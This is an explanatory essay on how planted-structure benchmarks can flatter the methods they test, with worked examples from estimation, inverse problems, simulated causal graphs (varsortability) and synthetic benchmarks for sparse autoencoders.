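# How planted-structure benchmarks can flatter the methods they are meant to test

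## What a planted-structure benchmark is and how it can favour a method

A planted-structure benchmark tests whether a method can find an answer that the benchmark's makers have put into the data or into a model. To test a technique for discovering causes, for example, a researcher can write a short program in which one variable drives another, run it to produce data, and check whether the technique identifies, from the data alone, which variable drives which. Researchers use the same approach to test tools that look for meaningful parts inside neural networks, methods that infer what people want from their choices, and detectors of fraud, faults and hidden behaviour. Statisticians call this kind of test a simulation study, and new statistical methods are often published with one.

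Benchmark makers plant answers because real data seldom comes with known ones. No engineer writes the computations inside a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's numbers until the outputs come out right, so there is no design document for checking a tool's account of what some part of the network does. Records of people's choices don't include the preferences behind them, and a bank's list of frauds includes only the ones it caught. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in data recorded over time, describes the same difficulty for the global weather and the human brain, where a definitive list of causes is notoriously hard to obtain.

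Engineers call their version of this device the method of manufactured solutions. *Rigid Bodies as Accidental Seismoscopes* (2026) estimates how hard the ground shook in an earthquake from the way rigid objects moved. Nobody has an independent record, for a real earthquake, of the quantity the calculation is meant to return, so applying it to real earthquakes cannot show that it is exact. The paper therefore prescribes a motion, uses the equations to derive the shaking needed to produce it, and then runs the calculation on the motion. Any error comes from the recovery procedure alone.

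### The score on the benchmark and the score that matters

The generator is the procedure that produces the test data or test model. The method receives this data or model, without the planted answer, and returns its own answer. A recovery score measures how closely the two answers agree.

Write S(m, g) for the average recovery score of method m on generator g, with higher scores better. A user wants to know S(m, g*), where g* is the real process behind the data or the model they care about. Nobody can write g* down. The benchmark yields S(m, g₀), where g₀ is the generator its makers built. The flattery that method m enjoys is the difference:

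F(m) = S(m, g₀) − S(m, g*)

For two methods a and b, a line of algebra gives

S(a, g*) − S(b, g*) = [S(a, g₀) − S(b, g₀)] − [F(a) − F(b)]

The left side is the real lead of a over b, and the first bracket on the right is its lead on the benchmark. If the benchmark flatters both methods equally, the second bracket is zero, so the scores are too high but the ranking is right. The ranking reverses when a leads on the benchmark, but by less than the extra flattery it receives.

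For example, suppose we plant the number 5 as the centre and generate 100 points by adding random noise to it. One method estimates the centre using the mean of the points, and another uses their median. We score each method by the variance of its error, so lower is better. The noise is either normal (the bell curve) or Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

| Noise | Error variance of the mean | Error variance of the median |
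|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0155 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0116 |

The figures for the mean are the noise variance divided by 100. For the median, the standard large-sample formula is 1/(4nf²), where n is the number of points and f is the height of the noise distribution at its centre. This gives 0.0157 for normal noise and 0.0100 for Laplace noise, though with only 100 points the Laplace figure is still somewhat above 0.0100.

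The planted answer is 5 in both rows, but the better method differs. Suppose the benchmark uses normal noise and the real noise is Laplace. Let S be minus the error variance, so that higher is still better. The mean then leads the median by 0.0055 on the benchmark. The mean's flattery is 0.0100, while the median's is −0.0039 because the median does better on real data than on the benchmark. The difference in flattery, 0.0139, is larger than the mean's lead, so the mean loses by 0.0084 on real data.

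Part of that comes from the larger variance of Laplace noise of scale 1, which is 2. If the noise is rescaled to a variance of 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.0100 on real data, the same as on the benchmark, and the median has about 0.0058. The benchmark still ranks the mean first because it underestimates the median's accuracy on real data, even though its score for the mean is correct. Checking that a favoured method matches its published score would therefore not reveal the mistake.

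The reversal happens because the mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre under normal noise, while the median is the maximum-likelihood estimate under Laplace noise. A researcher who had just invented the mean and thought of noise as normal would simulate normal noise without meaning to cheat. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, argue that people who propose a statistical method usually also devise the data that test it, and are under pressure to show that the new method wins. They quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who thought it "very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison" and easy to cheat inadvertently, by using favourable examples or tuning the older method half-heartedly. They propose separating the two jobs, so that a new method is tested on generators that other people have already built.

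Separating the jobs removes a motive to favour a method, but it does not measure F(m). More simulation does not measure it either, because, as Bartoš and colleagues concede, simulations alone cannot establish how close a generator is to reality. That judgement requires knowledge of the subject. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) observe that data simulated from the rules of a game or the law of gravity can be reliable with hardly any real data, whereas data built on poor assumptions can mislead even when its makers started from real records. The structures planted in networks, preferences and anomalies are not based on rules as well established as these.

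Researchers sometimes defend a convenient generator by arguing that it inflates every method's results equally. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compares several error measures for training networks that process images, and uses one process to generate both the training and test images. The paper predicts that a different process might lower the quality of the results but leave the ranking of the measures unchanged, and it reports the same ranking at different blur widths. This is some evidence that the generator inflates all the results equally, but blur width is only one setting within a single generator. Varying it is like varying the amount of normal noise in the example above, which would never have stopped the mean from ranking first.

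A generator can also make methods score alike when their scores should differ. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) compared three prediction methods on artificial records from CTGAN, a neural network that imitates tables of data. The artificial records closely resembled the real ones overall, but they poorly reproduced the similarity between individuals in the same group and failed the authors' own quality check. The three methods showed no meaningful difference on these records. The authors attributed this result to the data and did not conclude that the methods were equally good.

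### Four routes to a misleading score

A benchmark can mislead about a method in at least four ways.

1. Assumption match: the generator obeys the assumptions the method relies on, so the test covers only conditions in which the method ought to work.
2. Planting by-product: the planting leaves an unintended clue, and a method can score well by following the clue without finding the structure.
3. Shared parts: the generator has a component in common with the method, or with the judge that scores it, so an error in that component appears on both sides and cancels out.
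4. An untrue answer: the planted answer describes what the makers meant to put in, while the finished data or model contains something else.

The mean and the median are the mildest case of assumption match. Butler and colleagues work through a case in which the generator favours one whole approach to causal inference over another. Their example has two series, X and Y, with no random noise. Each value of X depends on the previous value of X, and each value of Y depends on the previous values of both, so X drives Y but Y never drives X. Granger causality infers a cause wherever the past of one series improves the prediction of another. In this system, two successive values of Y are enough to calculate X exactly, so the test also reports, falsely, that Y drives X. Convergent cross mapping, a method designed for systems without randomness, tests whether X can be reconstructed from Y in this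 way and treats success as a sign that X drives Y. However, measurement noise and random dynamics can make it unreliable. The noise level in a benchmark of these two methods therefore largely determines which one wins. Butler and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should map the conditions under which each method applies instead of searching for a universal winner.

By-products are harder to foresee because the benchmark's makers never intended them. In some simulators of causal systems, a method can score well by using each variable's variance. A wrong answer in the benchmark can hurt a good method as easily as it helps a bad one. If someone inserts "anomalies" into a table at random and a few land among ordinary values, a detector that correctly ignores them loses marks, and one that flags them gains marks.

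### The "inverse crime"

An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to what produced them, such as finding an object's shape from its echoes. A computer usually does this with a forward model, which predicts the measurements a supposed object would give, and a procedure that adjusts the supposed object until the predictions match the measurements. When the same forward model also produces the test data, the test and the method share a part. Researchers in this field have called this the "inverse crime" since the 1990s.

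In *The inverse crime*, Armand Wirgin credits the phrase "inverse crime" to David Colton and Rainer Kress, and finds it in both the 1992 edition of their textbook and the second edition, *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (1998). In the passages Wirgin quotes, they warn of "trivial inversion" and ask for test data from a program with "no connection to the inverse solver". By 2007 the phrase was in the subtitle of a much-cited article, Kaipio and Somersalo's *Statistical inverse problems*.

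The mechanism takes one line to state. Following the university course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, let K be the forward model used for the inversion and x the true object. Any measurement y then splits into three parts:

y = Kx + e_model + e

Here e is noise and e_model is the error from any mismatch between K and the real measuring process. If K also generated the data, e_model is zero by construction, so the test omits one of the main difficulties of the real problem.

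How much that matters depends on how good K is. *When is the combined load identifiable from a stress-intensity profile?* (2026) compares an exact forward map with one learned by a neural model on the task of recovering the proportions of three loads on a cracked part from the stresses along the crack. With the exact map and no noise, the error in the recovered proportions was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero to the precision of the computer. With the learned map, the same solver had an average error of about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2. A better learned map would reduce that error, but an engineer with a real cracked part also has an imperfect map, and the result with the exact map doesn't show how much error that imperfection adds.

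Machine learning has made it less clear what counts as an inverse crime. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) accepts that an inverse crime can artificially lower a method's measured error, but denies committing one. The same software generated its training examples and test data, but its method worked only from the examples and never used the software to solve the problem. The paper adds that in practice the same device might well produce both sets. The course notes are stricter. They count training and testing on the output of one simplified pipeline as an inverse crime, because a network can learn the pipeline's simplifications from its examples. This stricter reading is better when the generator is a stand-in for reality, because a learned method then contains a copy of the stand-in. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a learned method for inverse problems, follows the stricter reading.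 For one task, it was trained on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tested on data from cruder fourth- and sixth-order schemes as well.

Nobody can fully meet the demand for "no connection", because the generator and the model inside the method should both resemble the physical system, and if both are good they will resemble each other. In practice, the compromise is a generator richer than the method's own model. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of how to image the inside of the body from electrical measurements on the skin, William Lionheart recommends at least generating the data on a much finer grid than the one used for the reconstruction, and one that does not simply subdivide it.

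### What a failure tells and what a pass tells

A matched test is still useful. Lionheart calls it the natural first test of a new reconstruction program. The tester generates data with the program's own forward model, adds no noise, and checks whether the program recovers the planted object. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the program. The crack study describes the kind of fault this test can expose. An earlier version of its software had shown a large error of roughly the same size in every case, which the authors traced to a step that rescaled the solutions after the calculation. On messy data, an error like that might be mistaken for the difficulty of the problem, but it can't be explained that way in a test where the error should be zero.

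Researchers also match generator and method on purpose, to study one source of error at a time. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction based on a blurred piecewise constant object model* (2012) includes an openly labelled "inverse crime" study, which checks that a medical imaging method approaches the true object when its model is exactly right. The study uses 128 views of the object, then only 9, and is then repeated with noise. *Effects of Interpolation Error and Bias on the Random Mesh Finite Element Method for Inverse Problems* (2025) generates data on a grid of 1,000 elements and solves on grids of 10, 20 or 40, with almost everything else the same. The paper acknowledges that such similarity can count as bad practice, but uses it so that any remaining error must come from the coarseness of the grid.

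Wirgin goes further and defends the inverse crime, which is testing a method on data generated by the exact model the method uses. Suppose someone wants to locate a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. At a single frequency, a mirror shifted by half a wavelength sends back an identical wave, so infinitely many positions fit the data equally well, and no algorithm could tell from that measurement which is right. Such a test reveals this ambiguity and points to the cure, which is to measure at a second frequency and keep the position that fits both.

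Wirgin's other argument is weaker. He generates data from a formula with a squared term and solves with a formula that lacks it. The estimate is p + rp², where p is the true value and r is the size of the squared term relative to the linear one. With p and r both equal to 0.5, the estimate is 0.625, which is 25 per cent too high. Wirgin takes this as a reason to use the same formula for both steps if one wants accurate answers. But if the real system has a squared term and the method does not, users will get that 25 per cent error, and a test that used the method's own formula to generate the data would not have revealed it.

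We therefore learn more when a method fails a matched test than when it passes. The claim made for a method is usually that it recovers the structure when certain assumptions hold, and the matched generator makes them hold. A failure contradicts that claim or shows that the software does not implement the method correctly. It also leaves little reason to hope for better results on real data, where the assumptions hold less well. A pass is equally consistent with the method working widely and with it working only on data from that generator.

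Suppose, using invented numbers, that methods which would work on real data pass a matched test 98 times in 100, and methods which would not still pass 90 times in 100. Someone who starts at even odds that a method works should move to 52 per cent after a pass and to 17 per cent after a failure. To make a pass stronger evidence, the benchmark's makers need a generator on which more of the methods that would fail on real data also fail the test. Mixing growing proportions of Laplace noise into the normal noise would do that for the mean.

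A failure deserves this weight only if the benchmark is sound. A good method will fail if the planted answer is wrong about the object, or if the data do not determine the answer, as with the mirror at one frequency. If the generator breaks the method's stated assumptions, a failure does not refute the method's claim, and it matters only to users whose data break the same assumptions.

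## Simulated causal graphs whose answer could be read from the variances

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. The result is a graph with no loops and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Researchers usually test their methods on simulated data. The common generator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes every variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise (a linear additive noise model). With the settings most researchers used, much of the graph could also be inferred from the variances of the simulated variables.

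### How the variances gave away the order

Suppose the planted graph is the chain X → Y → Z, with both weights equal to 1.5 and noise of variance 1 at every variable. Multiplying a variable by 1.5 multiplies its variance by 2.25, and independent noise adds its own variance on top:

Var(X) = 1
Var(Y) = 2.25 × 1 + 1 = 3.25
Var(Z) = 2.25 × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31

Sorting the three variables from smallest to largest variance gives their causal order without using any information about how they are related.

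In theory, this chain should be hard to orient. The reversed chain Z → Y → X and the fork X ← Y → Z also imply that X and Z are correlated, but not once Y is held fixed. If the noise is normal and its size at each variable is unknown, all three graphs can produce the same data. They belong to one Markov equivalence class. Choosing among them requires a further assumption, and the simulated variances happened to provide one. In real data, the variances also depend on the units. If Z is a length, recording it in metres instead of centimetres divides its variance by 10,000.

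Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, called this pattern varsortability and measured it from 0 to 1 as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with more variance than the one they started from. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the loop-free kind of graph described above.) Ties count as half, and a pair of variables counts once for each length of path between them. The chain has three paths, X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and each ends at a variable with more variance, so its varsortability is 1. If we record Y in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 0.0325, below the variance of X, and varsortability drops to 2/3. A value of 0.5 means that ordering the variables by variance is no better than ordering them at random.

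The usual generator draws weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign. Two thirds of the draws are larger than 1 in size, which guarantees that the effect varies more than the cause. Smaller weights often give the same result, because the effect has its own noise and may have other causes. In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

A baseline called sortnregress tests how well a graph can be recovered by ordering its variables by variance. It sorts the variables, then regresses each one on all those before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow in the graph. The comparison with established algorithms used random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 samples per dataset and ten repetitions of each setting. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods that recast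 the search for a graph as a smooth optimisation problem and had done remarkably well on such simulations.

Reisach and colleagues then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to mean 0 and variance 1. This leaves the planted graph unchanged but removes all information from the variances, so the baseline necessarily fell to the level of a random ordering. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise at every variable also did far worse. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved. Its first optimisation steps favour arrows into variables with little variance, which is usually the wrong direction on the raw data.

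NOTEARS can depend on the variances even though it has no step that sorts them, because it looks for the graph with the smallest total squared prediction error. For X and Y from the chain, the graph X → Y leaves an error of 1 for X, which nothing predicts, and 1 for Y, a total of 2. The graph Y → X leaves 3.25 for Y and 0.31 for X, a total of 3.56, so NOTEARS selects the correct arrow. After standardising, both graphs total 1.31 and are tied. If we instead record X in units a tenth of the size, its variance becomes 100. The totals are then 101 for X → Y and 34 for Y → X, so NOTEARS selects the wrong arrow.

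### Why standardising was not enough

Rescaling a variable does not change its correlations. In the chain, the correlation is 0.83 between X and Y and 0.94 between Y and Z. The noise has variance 1 at each step, but the variance inherited from the cause keeps growing, so each variable follows its cause more closely than the one before. A good guess at the causal direction is therefore the direction in which correlations between neighbours rise. Reisach and colleagues tried this rule in 2021 on simulated chains with the usual weights, where random guessing would be right half the time.

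| Variables in the chain | Sorting by variance, raw data | Sorting by variance, standardised data | Following the correlations, standardised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 50.2% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |

An earlier remedy shrinks the weights so that the variables have similar scales. It did not work well either, because sorting by variance still oriented 84.7 per cent of the three-variable chains correctly.

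*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from chains to graphs in general. For each variable, R² is the fraction of its variance explained by a regression on all the others. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of the variance. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.69 for X, 0.91 for Y and 0.88 for Z. Z is slightly below Y because Y has a neighbour on each side to predict it, so R²-sortability is 2/3.

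They also showed that the pattern must appear in long chains if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive. The variance then grows without limit along the chain, and R² approaches 1. For weights spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, that average is about 0.16. With every weight at 1.5, the twentieth variable has a standard deviation nearly 3,000 times that of the first, and its own noise makes up about one nine-millionth of its variance. Standardising such data removes the growth in variance, but the later variables still have almost no randomness of their own.

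A baseline that sorts variables by R² instead of variance was competitive on standardised data. The 2023 tests used 1,000 simulated models with 20 variables each. On graphs whose arrows were spread evenly, the baseline beat PC, an algorithm based on independence tests, when R²-sortability was close to 1, and it matched or beat FGES, which searches greedily for the best-scoring equivalence class. On graphs with a few highly connected variables, it beat both algorithms except at the lowest values of R²-sortability.

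### Generators built to remove the clue

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024), Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues made a one-line change to the generator so that it standardises each variable before using it to compute its effects. In the chain, Y still has variance 3.25 at first, but it is rescaled to 1 before Z is computed. Z then also has variance 3.25 before rescaling, and both neighbouring correlations are 0.83. The reversed chain would produce the same variances and correlations.

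The change also stops the later variables from becoming nearly deterministic. In a linear model of this kind, let σ² be the noise variance, m the largest number of direct causes of any variable, and w the largest weight in size. The causes can then explain at most

1 − σ²/(m²w² + σ²)

of any variable's variance. For the chain this is 0.69, however long the chain grows.

Ormaniec and colleagues proved two results for graphs that contain no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. If the noise variances are equal and every weight exceeds 1 in size, data standardised after simulation determine all but at most one arrow in each part of the graph that the equivalence class leaves undecided. Under internal standardisation with normal noise, the data determine none of those arrows. The second result does not extend to every graph, so some structure can still be found in other graphs.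 In simulations with common kinds of graph, R²-sortability stayed near 0.5, though it might move away from 0.5 in other settings.

On these data the R² baseline lost its advantage. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated causal systems to predict their graphs, also lost its advantage, which suggests that it had learned the correlation pattern from its training data. PC and GES (FGES is a faster version of GES) did better than they had on data standardised after generation, especially in large systems. The old generator had therefore lowered the scores of PC and GES as well as inflating those of other methods.

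Ormaniec and colleagues also concluded that losing the variance order may not be the only reason NOTEARS does badly on standardised data. Its squared-error criterion suits equal noise variances, and standardising the chain after generating the data changes them from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.31 and 0.12. They based the conclusion on scores from systems they built to keep a varsortability of 0.99 but have the unequal noise of standardised models. The two explanations have much the same consequence for a user, because whether noise variances are equal also depends on the units, and someone with proteins in one column and temperatures in another has no reason to expect them to be.

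*Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (Andrews and Kummerfeld, 2024) starts from the correlations instead of the weights. Its DaO method (the "DAG-adaptation of the Onion method") takes a graph and draws uniformly from all the correlation matrices that the graph allows. It adds one variable at a time, choosing each new variable's correlations so that only its parents in the graph affect it directly. Every variable has variance 1, so causal discovery algorithms cannot exploit varsortability. Once the graph is fixed, an author has no settings left to tune in favour of a new algorithm.

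The difference shows even in a graph with a single arrow. With weights between 0.5 and 2 and unit noise, the correlation between cause and effect is between 0.45 and 0.89 in size. Internal standardisation does not change that range. DaO draws the correlation uniformly from −1 to 1, so a tenth of its arrows are weaker than 0.1 in size and another tenth are stronger than 0.9. An algorithm that misses weak links would therefore make errors on DaO that it could not make on the other two.

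The drawback of DaO, which Andrews and Kummerfeld acknowledge, is that its data do not resemble brain scans, climate records, molecular biology data or health records. They defend the uniform draw as a fair expression of ignorance when an algorithm is not meant for a particular field. That is reasonable for a general-purpose comparison, but a high average over all possible correlation matrices may be a poor guide to performance in the small region where one field's data lie.

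### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A generator with an accidental clue removed still satisfies most of the methods' assumptions. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) broke the usual generator's assumptions in eight ways and ran twelve methods on more than 2,400 datasets. The table gives some of their results for linear methods on ten-variable graphs. The score is the structural intervention distance, which is the number of ordered pairs of variables, out of 90, for which using the recovered graph would lead to a wrong answer about how changing the first variable affects the second. Lower scores are better.

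| What the generator does | NOTEARS | PC | GES | Sorting by variance | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the usual assumptions | 1.8 | 40.9 | 32.0 | 8.4 | 57.9 |
| Adds hidden common causes | 9.5 | 58.1 | 42.6 | 12.6 | 67.8 |
| Adds measurement error | 19.6 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 11.4 | 60.4 |
| Makes samples depend on earlier ones | 27.5 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 16.5 | 62.0 |
| Mixes two levels of noise | 5.4 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 8.6 | 57.7 |
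| Makes some causal paths cancel out | 3.1 | 40.6 | 39.0 | 13.5 | 60.7 |
| Deletes values at random | 6.4 | 44.8 | 25.4 | 9.3 | 63.1 |
| Replaces linear effects with curved ones | 58.3 | 64.9 | 57.8 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| Standardises the data | 60.5 | 40.9 | 32.0 | 54.5 | 64.0 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and its relatives are robust to the common violations, except changes of scale. The table supports that for this generator, but it is weaker evidence about real data because several of the violations preserve the order of the variances. The variance of the measurement error, for instance, is proportional to that of each variable, so the error multiplies all the variances by the same factor. At the mildest setting, the chain's variances go from 1, 3.25 and 8.31 to 1.2, 3.9 and 9.98. Deleting records at random also preserves the order. A method that relied on that order would therefore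 look robust in these rows too, as the sorting baseline does. The baseline even beats NOTEARS under measurement error, dependence between samples and curved effects.

Sorting does not explain all of NOTEARS's performance, however. When causal paths cancel out, the variance order becomes less reliable and the baseline's error rises from 8.4 to 13.5, while NOTEARS's rises from 1.8 to 3.1. NOTEARS also places individual arrows more accurately. Under measurement error, its graphs needed 12.5 corrections on average, compared with 19.6 for the baseline. Measuring how much of its robustness remains without the variance clue would require applying each violation to data from a generator such as Ormaniec and colleagues'.

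The nonlinear half of the benchmark has a clear case of data that suit one method's assumptions. When the curved effects were drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random smooth functions, the method CAM did best under nearly every violation. Yi and colleagues suspected that these curves favored CAM because they fit its assumptions, so they generated the effects with small neural networks instead. On data with two levels of noise, CAM had scored 21.7 against 42.6 for NOTEARS-MLP, a neural-network version of NOTEARS (lower is better). With the new curves, CAM scored 49.1 and NOTEARS-MLP 34.3. Yi and colleagues call this the fairer comparison, but the new generator may only have moved the advantage from CAM to NOTEARS-MLP. It comes from the paper that introduced NOTEARS-MLP, which also represents effects with neural networks.

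### Whether real data carry the same pattern

Sorting by variance is a legitimate method where variance grows from cause to effect and the units are comparable. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues similarly argued that researchers could assume high R²-sortability when they have grounds for it, but should state the assumption openly. Variance may not grow this way everywhere, since continued growth would soon take variables outside any plausible range. Comparable units do not guarantee the pattern either. In an example from the 2021 paper, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are lengths, but the cause may well vary more than the effect.

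Few measurements have been made on real systems. The usual test case is a set of 853 observations of 11 signalling proteins, for which biologists have agreed on a graph with 17 arrows. Its varsortability averaged 0.57 over resampled data in the 2021 paper and 0.65 in the 2023 one, both far below the 0.94 of the simulations. Its R²-sortability was 0.82, well above chance. No algorithm did well on it, and the large gaps between methods in the simulations mostly disappeared. The average intervention distance from the agreed graph was 43.7 for PC, 45.1 for sorting by variance, 48.1 for sorting by R² and 48.4 for FGES, compared with 53 for a graph with no arrows.

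*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites measurements by Lohse and Wahl on two real systems recorded over time. One was river flows, where the positions of the measuring stations indicate which flows affect which. The other was a Causal Chamber, a laboratory device whose causal links the researcher controls. The two systems were at opposite extremes of sortability, both by variance and by a variant of R². A generator whose data always has high sortability, or always has a sortability of 0.5, would therefore misrepresent at least one of them. Reisach and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include data at several levels of R²-sortability and report the sorting baseline's score at each.

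## Synthetic sparse features as a test of sparse autoencoders

The simulators of causal graphs unintentionally produced data that revealed part of the answer. With sparse autoencoders, the match between test and method is easy to see, because researchers generate the test data from the same formula that the method tries to invert.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activation a and computes a strength f for each dictionary entry, with most strengths equal to zero. Its decoder holds a direction w for each entry and adds up the active ones:

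â = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + constant

Training minimizes the squared error between a and â while keeping the number of active entries small. Researchers call these entries latents and work out what each one means after training, from the texts that activate it.

### The hypothesis written as a generator

Searching for directions makes sense if the network uses them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but many thousands that overlap slightly. This overlap, known as superposition, causes little interference when few concepts are present at once.

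Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that this hypothesis also describes a way to generate activations, and that an SAE is an attempt to reverse that process. To make test data, a researcher picks random directions, selects a few for each sample, gives each one a strength and adds them up. Such data satisfy the SAE's main assumption by construction.

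In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture ran an early test of this kind. They planted twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, with some active more often than others. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the activation strengths. The SAE found nearly all of the planted directions, although the researchers had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding them. This held over almost a tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the planted one. The results on a small language model looked so different that the researchers planned to alter the toy data until the two sets of results agreed.

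### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Later papers mostly used their own small generators, some with fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a much larger, standard test with 16,384 planted features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. The test builds each activation in five steps.

1. Each feature has its own firing rate. The rates follow a Zipf distribution, like the frequencies of words, and range from 0.4 for the commonest feature down to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator draws which features fire, with weak correlations among them.
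2. Some 10,880 features form 128 family trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire. "Dog" and "bird" would be siblings under "animal".
3. Each firing feature receives a strength from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and a spread of around 0.5. Negative draws become zero.
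4. The generator scales each child's strength up or down with its parent's.
5. It adds everything up.

In symbols, feature i has direction dᵢ, zᵢ is 1 if it fires and 0 if not, and εᵢ is standard normal noise. Leaving out the adjustment for parents, the activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where cᵢ = zᵢ · max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

and b is a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are active at once. The cosine between a feature's direction and that of its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

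Five types of SAE were trained on 200 million activations each. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, with between 15 and 45 active on average.

Two recovery scores compare the SAE with the planted answer. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is about directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs:

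MCC = (1/4096) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ₍ⱼ₎|

Here i(j) is the feature paired with latent j, and all directions have length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15, since a random direction comes about that close to the nearest of 16,384 others.

F1 measures how closely each latent's firings coincide with those of the planted feature nearest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings in which that feature was active, and recall R is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fired. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the latents. Two latents may share the same nearest feature, so a high F1 does not guarantee that the SAE has found 4,096 different features.

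### Better reconstruction with worse recovery

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Their latents are arranged in nested groups (the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096), and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This requirement reduces accuracy, and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the planted labels, reached a mean F1 of 0.974.

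Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, reconstructing activations better than the other four types but recovering the planted features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits the still-unexplained part of the activation and then subtracting its contribution.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap grew, the other types of SAE reconstructed the data less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better while recovering the features less well.

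This may be because an encoder that chooses its latents flexibly enough can explain much of the data with the wrong ones. Suppose a dictionary holds 4,096 random directions, unrelated to the planted features. In 1,536 dimensions, the direction closest to a random vector accounts for about 1 per cent of that vector's squared length. In 256 dimensions, it accounts for more than 5 per cent, and a greedy method can repeat this selection 25 times per activation. A researcher who didn't know the planted features would see only the improved reconstruction.

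### Whether the fault lies in the SAEs

SAEs have disappointed on real language models, and a common explanation is that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't quite hold there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the hypothesis holds exactly in their synthetic data and SAEs still fall short. They conclude that the "bottleneck is in the SAE architectures and training dynamics themselves".

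A failure on a matched test is strong evidence against a method, provided the data determine the answer. The probes are some evidence that they do, but they were trained with labels. Better evidence came soon afterwards in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), where Chanin describes instructing the AI model Claude to raise scores on the benchmark. Within about two days, and with some hints, Claude had redesigned the Matryoshka SAE and raised its F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and its MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that refines its initial estimate, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. Bussmann, who led the original work on Matryoshka SAEs, replied that a different refinement, also found by Claude, had reached an F1 of 0.989. These SAEs were trained without labels, so the data did contain information that the old encoders had missed.

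The narrow dictionary complicates the conclusion about directions. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot represent all 16,384 features. It could still score 1 on both measures, as shown by an oracle in Chanin's later audit of SAE metrics, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The oracle holds 4,096 of the planted directions, and each of its latents fires exactly when its feature is active. But training does not reward an SAE for becoming that oracle.

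Suppose a sparse autoencoder has only one latent for two features, a parent and a child. The features are at right angles to each other and fire with strength 1, and the child is active half the time that the parent is. If the latent points along the parent, the average squared error is 0.5, because the reconstruction omits the child whenever the child fires. Tilting the latent 32 degrees towards the child cuts the error to 0.19. Training therefore produces the tilted latent, whose cosine similarity to the parent is only 0.85.

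Chanin measured this effect on the benchmark by training a decoder with 4,096 latents and giving it the true strengths, which ruled out encoder mistakes. The decoder's MCC was about 0.87.

| Method | Uses the planted answer | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE in the original tests | No | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE redesigned by Claude | Only to choose the design | 0.97 | 0.84 |
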